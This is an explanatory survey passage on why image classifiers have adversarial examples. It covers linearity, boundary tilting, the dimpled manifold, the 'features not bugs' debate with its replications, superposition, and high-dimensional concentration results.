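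"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that robustness is possible despite this linear behaviour, because a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle keep its output constant around each training image and still separate the classes. Adversarial training with FGSM cut a maxout network's error under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, examples made for the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the adversarially trained network itself. This is a symptom of gradient masking, so the true improvement may have been smaller.

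### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the derivation accounts for the growth of the shift εmn with the number of pixels but ignores the growth of the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same typical sizes, the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

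They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both misread 2.7% of unaltered digits. To fool them on 99% of digits, the attack needed an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (Dube, 2018) makes the same objection, calling the score a "moving target", and concludes that linear models don't have adversarial examples.

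Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives the same weight, m, to all 5,000 pixels on the right. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which puts the image halfway between the classes. At ε = 0.25 the attack shifts the score by 1,250m, about 70 times as much as random noise would, but the boundary is 2,500m away.

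Tanay and Griffin also argue that the weakness of a simple digit classifier doesn't explain the weakness of a deep network. Perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are faint and look like static.

This is a good objection to the claim that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, at least for photographs. It does not refute the weaker claim that a network's scores change almost in proportion to a small perturbation, because a network can be nearly linear around each photograph and still have a gradient that looks like noise.

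### When does image size matter?

The effect of image size depends on whether the attack's shift must exceed random noise or the score itself. Suppose a small image of a digit has a score of 100m. Enlarging the image to 200×200 by copying pixels, while keeping the weights the same size, multiplies the score by 51.

| | 28×28 digit | 200×200 digit |
|---|---|---|
| Score to overcome | 100m | 5,100m |
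| Shift from the attack at ε = 0.25 | 196m | 10,000m |
| Typical shift from random changes of 0.25 | 7m | 50m |
| Smallest ε that reaches the boundary | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Random change per pixel with a typical shift equal to the score | 3.6 | 26 |

As Tanay and Griffin found, the attack needs the same ε at both image sizes. But random noise is much less effective relative to the attack in the larger image. For its typical shift to match the score, noise would have to change pixels by 3.6 times the full range from black to white in the small image and 26 times in the large one. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument therefore explains why an attack succeeds where noise of equal size fails, but not why the attack needs only a small ε.

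The table assumes that the weights match the pattern that distinguishes the classes, so the terms of w·x add up as the attack's terms do. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of w·x largely cancel and the score grows only as √n. The attack's shift still grows as n, so larger images become easier to attack.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that networks begin training in this second state. Programmers usually set the starting weights at random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. The shift εmn is then proportional to ε × n/√n, or ε√n, while the score keeps the same typical size. This corrects the linear growth that Goodfellow and colleagues derived. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that untrained networks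 of most common designs follow the same √n rule, although the proof doesn't cover networks with connections that skip layers.

Training could in principle remove this weakness. To test this, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. As the pictures got larger, the total size of the gradient entries still grew roughly as √n and the networks became easier to fool, but accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the networks and how they were trained. Stronger adversarial training reduced the effect of image size and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

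Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also provide the best evidence here that trained networks are nearly linear over small distances. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. A network's average gradient size almost completely determined how often the attack worked, whichever training method they had used. Penalising large gradients during training protected networks about as well as adversarial training. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, so curvature could matter more at that size.

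Larger photographs are also easier to attack, but the pattern is less regular. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three sets of images, each at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. For four undefended networks that classified food photographs, the root-mean-square change needed to fool them on 90% of images was 2.6 to 5.3 times smaller at the largest size than at the smallest. Under the √n rule alone, it would be about 6 times smaller.

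Larger photographs contain extra detail that copying pixels does not add, and both the network and the attacker might be able to use it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also reports that robustness generally fell as images grew, although it was worse for very small images too under all except one of the paper's attacks.

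### Tilted decision boundaries

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, and that it can do so without causing errors on ordinary images. Suppose the centres of two classes lie at −1 and +1 on a horizontal line, and the images hardly vary vertically. A vertical boundary halfway between the classes is a distance of 1 from each centre. Tilting it until it runs almost along the line changes very few labels, because few images lie far enough above or below the line to fall on the wrong side. But tilting the boundary by δ reduces its distance from each centre to cos δ, which is 0.17 at 80° and 0.017 at 89°.

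When the boundary is strongly tilted, an attacker can cross it with a short step in a direction in which real images hardly vary, so the step doesn't make the image look like the other class. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example in which the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of images but brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

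They blame overfitting for the tilt. A classifier can use tiny, accidental differences between training images to fit the last few difficult cases, which tilts its boundary. Regularisation discourages this by penalising large weights. In a version of the black-and-white problem with 5% of the images replaced by pure noise, a regularised classifier's boundary tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, but its boundary tilted by 87° and nearly invisible perturbations could fool it.

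In telling 3s from 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. Error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. With weak regularisation, the perturbations became faint and looked like static, as they do on ImageNet, even though the classifier was still linear. Dube's conclusion that linear models don't have adversarial examples is therefore wrong. Tanay and Griffin's visible MNIST perturbations came partly from strong regularisation and are not a general property of linear classifiers.

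Regularisation stopped protecting against small perturbations when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training, as is common. One method, called whitening, gives every direction the same variance, which greatly magnifies directions where the images barely differ. With the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the classifier misread only 1.5% of new digits, but its tilt was almost exactly 90° and the smallest successful perturbations had a length of around 10⁻¹⁸. Overfitting in the usual sense can't explain this result, because a classifier that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data, and this one did well.

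No one can measure a single tilt angle for a deep network, so Tanay and Griffin could only suggest that something similar happens there. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested the idea on small networks with two inputs. Ordinary training produced a tilted boundary, and adversarial training removed the tilt, more completely when the training attack was stronger. On MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, they also found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stayed closer to realistic images. This fits the tilting account, but Kim and colleagues present it as a conjecture.

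Overfitting to one training set also doesn't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, as Szegedy and colleagues had already argued. However, both networks could share a tilt, like the one in the whitening test, towards directions in which the whole dataset varies little.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer a related account for deep networks. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. They propose that training has two phases:

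1. In a quick clinging phase, the decision boundary moves close to the image surface along its whole extent.
2. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow dents that put each training image on its correct side.

On this account, the boundary is like a dented sheet, with a cat picture just above it and a picture of guacamole just below. An attacker can take the cat across the boundary with a short step straight through the sheet, instead of moving it along the surface towards the distant guacamole pictures. This step looks like noise because it leads away from natural images. The network's scores also change steeply in this direction, which lets the dents stay shallow and makes training easier, but adversarial training deepens them.

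Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly at first and then fluctuated without falling further, as the account predicts. But the distance was already small before training, so this network is weaker evidence of clinging than the small ones.

They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate the image surface. They split adversarial perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the label, while the part along the surface had hardly any effect. Attacks restricted to the surface needed much larger changes and produced recognisable features, such as a shortened wing when turning a plane into a bird.

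The number of dimensions could account for much of this. Shamir and colleagues estimate that the surface has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the full space. A random direction would then have, on average, only about 10% to 32% of its length along the surface. So even if a network were no steeper away from the surface than along it, its perturbations would be mostly perpendicular, and an attack confined to the surface would need to be about 3 to 10 times as long as an unrestricted one. Only a larger difference would be clear evidence of the steep perpendicular slopes that the account proposes.

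Shamir and colleagues regard boundary tilting as what their own account looks like up close. But the two accounts differ over whether the weakness is a mistake in training. Tanay and Griffin hope that better regularisation could remove it, while Shamir and colleagues expect any method that flattens the slopes to make training harder and the network less accurate. The loss of accuracy that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw under strong adversarial training fits the second view, but it does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

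### Why is the boundary so close?

In a nearly linear network, the size of the smallest successful perturbation depends on how far the correct label's score leads a rival label's and how steeply that lead falls as the pixels change. Under an L∞ limit, the smallest successful change per pixel is about the lead divided by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient entries. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten multiplies both the lead and its gradient by ten, so the adversarial examples stay the same. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to show why the gradient is so large relative to the lead, not just that it is large.

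Local linearity explains well why single-step attacks succeed, why adversarial regions are broad and why random noise has little effect. It does not explain why the decision boundary lies so close to natural images, since the black-and-white problem shows that a perfectly linear classifier can have a distant boundary. The boundary-tilting and dimpled-manifold hypotheses try to explain this closeness, both using directions in which natural images hardly vary.

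Random starting weights could explain why such directions remain a weakness. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, each update adds multiples of training images to the weights, so the weights keep their random starting values in any direction where no training image has a component. These values don't affect the classifier's output on the training images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing an image in those directions. Deep networks may behave similarly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the gradients shrank at training images but grew at test images, and that this gap widened with image size roughly as √n. They suggest that away from its training images, a network tends to return to the gradients it had before training.

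However, leftover random weights cannot explain transfer, because two networks that start from different random weights should be weak in different directions. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their account and hope that the shared shape of the image surface will explain it. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to networks learning similar weights from similar data. If so, the networks learned from the images at least some of the directions that an attacker uses.

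## Do they reflect a fault in the network or a pattern in the data?

The directions an attacker uses could be faults of one network, such as leftover random weights or accidents of its training set. They could also be patterns that help to tell cats from dogs but that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many are real patterns, and tested this by training new networks on altered images.

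### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

where E is the average over images. A useful feature is robust if it still points towards the correct class, on average, after the worst perturbation r within the budget:

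E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is below zero. For example, a feature with a usefulness of 0.4 is robust if an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1 on every image, because the worst-case average is then 0.3. If the attacker can shift it by 1, the average falls to −0.6 and the feature points towards the wrong class. Ordinary training treats both kinds of feature alike because its objective depends only on how well they predict the label.

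Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. When the directions vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. Suppose the classes average +1 and −1 in a wide direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 in a narrow direction, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier then gives the narrow direction 40 times the weight of the wide one, and it is right 98.7% of the time. Moving each point 0.2 towards the other class along the narrow direction reduces its accuracy to 9%. A classifier that used only the wide direction would be right 84% of the time, and moving each point 0.2 towards the other class along the wide direction would reduce that only to 79%.

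Tanay and Griffin had also found large weights in directions where images hardly vary, and attributed them to overfitting. In this example, the direction with little variation predicts the label better, so a classifier should use it if accuracy is the only goal.

### Training on images filtered through a robust network

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those features should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

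1. Train a network adversarially.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random. Change its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last layer before the scores responds to it almost as it does to x.
3. Give the changed image the label of x.
4. Train a new network on the changed images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so only the features that the robust network uses should predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The attacks had L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, or about 1.1 and 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value.

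| Training images | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered through the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network. The robust network that supplied the filter still did much better, at 82.5%. Part of this gap is due to differences between filtered and natural images. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, the new network's accuracy under the smaller attack was 62.5% on filtered test images and 48.3% on the originals.

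Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later used AutoAttack to attack networks trained on filtered images and described their robustness as false. Yet at the L2 budget of 0.5, they measured an accuracy of 18.9%, close to the original 21.9%. Accuracy was lower mainly when they allowed a larger perturbation. When every pixel value could change by up to 4/255, which permits an L2 length of up to 0.87, they reported accuracies such as 12.4%. Filtering therefore gives real but limited robustness.

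### Training on adversarial examples with wrong labels

The other main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether the perturbations themselves contain patterns that predict the label:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target label for each training image.
3. Use PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network output that target.
4. Store the altered image with the target as its label.
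5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers chose the target labels in two ways. With random targets, every class was equally likely, so the visible object gave no information about the label. With deterministic targets, each image got the label of the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". The visible object predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would label every cat in the test set a deer and get 0% accuracy.

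| Training set | What the visible object predicts | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The correct label | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | Nothing | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | The next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either collection. With deterministic targets, the new network gave 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images their correct label and only 16.2% the next label, so it had relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible objects. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, 5.8% of the test images got their correct label and 65.5% got the next label, so the relabelling alone does not produce the effect.

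These results are hard to explain if the perturbations exploit only accidents of the first network. A second network could learn accidental patterns from the altered images, but they would not help it classify unaltered photographs. At least part of each typical perturbation must therefore resemble patterns that distinguish the classes in real photographs. The 43.7% accuracy does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns, because training on the altered images also led the second network to associate the visible objects with the wrong classes.

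### An account of transfer

Shared features would also explain transfer. If a faint pattern distinguishes cats from dogs throughout a collection of images, two networks trained on separate parts of it can both learn the pattern, and a perturbation that reverses it can fool both. This would explain why Tramèr and colleagues found attack directions that two networks shared. It also fits their artificial digit task, in which the classifiers used different features and each had perturbations that did not fool the other.

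To test a further prediction, Ilyas and colleagues made the deterministic training set with a ResNet-50 and trained networks of five different designs on it. The designs that learned most from this set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. This is only a correlation across five designs, but theories that attribute adversarial examples to accidental flaws in a single network do not predict it.

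### Replications and leakage

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal Distill in August, contains six comments from other researchers and replies from the original team. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each wrote new code for the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect, and none of the replications in the discussion failed.

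Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used deterministic targets and larger perturbations, and got results less favourable to the original interpretation. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2% of test images and the next label to 27.3%. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible objects had a stronger influence than the faint patterns. Even so, 23.7% is well above chance, and a network that had learned only from the visible objects would be expected to score 0%.

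Goh looked for another way the new network could have learned. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. The attack raises the feature to 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, so its average among these images is 0.1. Among images labelled "dog", the attack lowers the feature, and the average is −0.1. A network could learn from that small difference and then use the robust feature to classify real cats correctly. With deterministic targets in this two-class example, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog and has a value of −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would mistake real cats for dogs.

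To measure this leakage, Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) took ten linear features from a robust classifier and proved mathematically that they were robust. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the random-target images was 23.5% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. Trained on the deterministic-target images, it was 6.8% accurate, which is worse than guessing. The 23.5% should be compared with the CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%, but Goh uses 88%, which is the ImageNet figure. The leakage could be larger than Goh measured, since a deep network might find robust features that a linear classifier cannot.

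The random-target result is therefore weaker evidence for non-robust features than it first appears. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that leakage can occur and said they had designed the deterministic version partly to rule it out. Goh found no leakage in that version and judged it plausible that non-robust features supply most of its accuracy.

### Is the definition too broad?

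The formal definition of a non-robust feature held up less well than the experiments. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that is both useful and non-robust. For example, a feature could combine the blueness of the sky with a strongly weighted pattern of static. The blueness predicts the label and the static makes the sum easy to attack, but neither component does both. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real images.

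Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures cannot explain the result of the experiment with deterministic targets. An attack on the mixed feature would change the static and leave the sky as it was. The new network would then learn to connect the sky with the wrong label and would do badly on real photographs. In fact, the new networks did much better than guessing.

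### Adversarial examples with nothing useful to learn

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that behave like pure faults. Ordinary PGD moves the image towards the target label t for one network, f. Nakkiran added ten other networks trained on the same data, f₁ to f₁₀, and minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the ten networks on the correct label y. The table compares the two attacks at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns describe a network trained on the altered images with deterministic targets.

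| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | Correct label on test images | Next label on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network of the same design. A new network trained on them learned to give the label after the correct one. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

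However, the attack may do more than leave out useful features. Its extra term rewards any change that makes the ten networks more confident in the correct label, so it may add faint cat patterns to a picture of a cat. Since that picture is labeled "deer", the patterns would help teach the new network that cats are deer. This could be one reason why the next label did so much better than with PGD. The low transfer rate is more direct evidence that the successful part of the perturbation was specific to f.

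Nakkiran's other example uses data with no useful fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in each pixel, and 10% have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, but became fragile as it learned to fit the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's unregularised classifier had on a similar problem.

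Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the examples that were useless for training a new network were the ones that did not transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

A new network can also learn from wrong labels when the images are unperturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those images with the ResNet's wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the test set.

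Wallace also showed that the training images need not come from the task. A digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91% of real MNIST digits.

Wallace interprets all these results, including those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, in which a second network picks up what the first has learned by training on its answers. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had proposed the same thing, that features are distilled. A half-trained network might label a horse "frog" because of a green background, and a new network trained on that label could learn to connect green with frogs, which often gives the right answer on real pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that distillation alone does not explain why networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's examples,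 since the labels on those examples also matched the first network's answers.

The two explanations are compatible. Distillation describes how information reaches the new network, and the test on real photographs shows that some of that information is about the classes, not just the first network. Wallace's results show that high accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible patterns, because a network can also learn from visible features such as a green background. The experiment with deterministic targets is more specific evidence of invisible patterns because its visible objects consistently point to the wrong label.

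### Do the features help other kinds of learning?

Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should be useful beyond supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled images. They compared supervised learning with three methods that use images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of one picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise.

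They built training sets by matching a network's internal responses, as in the filtering experiment, once with a robust network and once with an ordinary one. After training a network by each method, they fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation and tested the classifier on natural images. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy from training on the original pictures, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

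| Training images | Method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of the four methods | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of learning. They compare them to backdoors, meaningless patterns planted in training images to trigger a chosen label. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. If shared features cause transfer, what a network learns to do must affect which features it shares with others.

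The comparison with a backdoor is overstated. Nobody plants a backdoor pattern in the ordinary test photographs, so learning it would not help a network classify them, whereas learning the patterns in the relabelling experiment did. Li and colleagues did not test that version, and their supervised score of 0.65 also comes from natural test images.

The way they built the non-robust set also favours their conclusion. Each image starts as a random photograph and still mostly resembles it after matching to an ordinary network. A method that learns without labels will mainly represent the visible object, which usually matches the label in the robust set but has nothing to do with it in the non-robust set. Low scores therefore show that these methods don't pick up the faint patterns well, but not that the patterns fail to predict labels. The scores do count against the idea that non-robust features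 are as generally useful as shapes and colours.

### More features than dimensions

One explanation, from research on the inner workings of networks, is that the fault lies in how a network stores its features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the common assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

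Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible. Each feature then typically overlaps with each of the others by about 0.2. One active feature changes the reading of another by about 0.2, which the network can learn to ignore. But an attacker can change the other 99 features by 0.1 each, in whichever direction raises the target feature's reading. This perturbation has an L2 length of about 1, and it raises the target's reading by 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2. Without overlap, a perturbation of length 1 could raise it by at most 1. The small feature changes add up much as small pixel changes do in a linear classifier.

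Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence. One is theoretical: they argue that superposition could account for many known facts about adversarial examples, including their noise-like appearance. Two more come from a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild them. Here the researchers could measure superposition directly, as the number of features stored per dimension. (Their printed formula divides by 100, the number of features, but it must divide by 20 to give this quantity.)

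They first varied the amount of superposition by training 30 toy networks on data with different shares of active features. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were easier to attack, except for a dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. They then reversed the test by training the toy networks adversarially. At the same sparsity, this reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared, it halved the typical interference.

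These are real interventions, but on a toy network very different from an image classifier. The network has no classes, so a successful attack increases its reconstruction error instead of producing a wrong label. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, not create it. The adversarially trained networks showed the same trend with the data held fixed. However, they were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so robustness depends on more than the number of stored features.

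The remaining evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of four sizes, including zero. Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. Its errors were smaller on the more robust networks, as we would expect if they had less superposition.

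They could think of no other reason for the smaller errors, but a robust network's outputs might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. The experiment therefore shows that robustness and this indirect measure of superposition are correlated, but not that reducing superposition would make ResNet-18 robust.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features that their autoencoder found in adversarial images. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, which is what an attack on many overlapping features should do. FGSM raised it only to 128. The large increase under PGD may partly come from the autoencoder working less well on inputs unlike its training data.

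Studying single neurons would test the theory only indirectly. If every neuron responded to only one concept, a layer could not hold more features than neurons, and superposition could not explain the attacks on it. But the theory could still be true if neurons seldom carried two unrelated concepts at the same time. Superposition works only because most features are absent from any one ordinary image, while an attacker tries to activate many of them at once. A neuron that responds mainly to one concept could also respond weakly to many others, and those weak responses could add up under attack. Measuring how neurons in image classifiers respond to adversarial examples would test the theory more directly.

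Superposition explains the relabelling experiment less well. Suppose one network raises its "dog" score when an attacker adds faint traces of wheels and leaves, because those features overlap with "dog". A new network trained on such images would learn that wheels and leaves indicate dogs, which would not help it recognise real dogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations combine useful parts of the network's computation. For training on them to improve accuracy on real photographs, or for the attack to transfer, different networks would probably need to arrange their features in similar ways. In the toy experiments, robust and non-robust networks trained at the same sparsity did arrange their features very similarly, but nobody has shown this for the image classifiers in the relabelling tests.

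### Can they be both?

The same network can have both "bug" and "feature" adversarial examples, even for a single photograph. PGD and Nakkiran's attack could each fool the same CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image, but PGD's perturbations often transferred to other networks, while Nakkiran's almost never did. A single perturbation can also combine the two. Nakkiran describes the PGD step as having one component that follows real differences between classes and another that is essentially random.

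Engstrom and colleagues accept this mixture, writing that they did not intend to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples result purely from the dataset. This position is more modest than the original paper's title, and the evidence supports it better. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) similarly concludes that these weaknesses are not just the result of overfitting to one training set.

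A pattern in the data can also be a fault from the user's point of view. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes ought not to matter. A faint texture may predict the label very well within CIFAR-10, but someone who wants a classifier to respond to the animal in the picture can reasonably call its reliance on that texture a bug.

The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. In Nakkiran's black-and-white problem, stopping the training early was enough to keep the network robust. Reducing overfitting would not help where the network relies on a fragile pattern that also predicts the label on new images. The training data or the goal of training would have to change. It is not known how much of an ordinary network's weakness comes from each source, because the relabelling experiments show only that useful patterns contribute,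 and Nakkiran's attack shows only that adversarial examples can exist without them.

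## Does high-dimensional geometry make them unavoidable?

Theorems published from 2018 onwards suggest that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier that makes a few mistakes has a misclassified point close to almost every input. They rely on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Better training or better data might therefore not remove adversarial examples, though they could in principle if overfitting or fragile patterns in the data were the whole cause.

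### Errors on a sphere

Suppose a classifier's inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and it mislabels a round cap that covers 1% of the surface. On an ordinary globe, the cap is a small patch around the north pole, far from most places. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions almost the whole surface lies near the equator. A point's height is one of 3,072 coordinates whose squares must add up to 1, so its typical size is 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A cap that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of just 2.33 times that, or 0.042.

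| Dimensions | Half of all points lie within this distance of an error | 99% of points lie within this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.74 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Distances are measured along the surface, where two random points are typically 1.57 apart. A cap is the best case for the classifier, because an error region of any other shape with the same area is at least as close to most points.

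The distance to an error shrinks only relative to the radius. If every coordinate keeps a typical size of 1, the radius grows as √n, and half the points lie within about 2.33 of an error for any large n, while the change per coordinate falls as n grows.

### Telling two spheres apart

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, tested this on artificial data. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. For any given error rate, a theorem sets an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error, whatever the model.

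Gilmer and colleagues trained three networks with very different designs and measured error rate and distance to the nearest error at several points during training, using PGD to search for that error. The relation between error rate and distance was similar for all three, and their decision boundaries looked well behaved given their error rates. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

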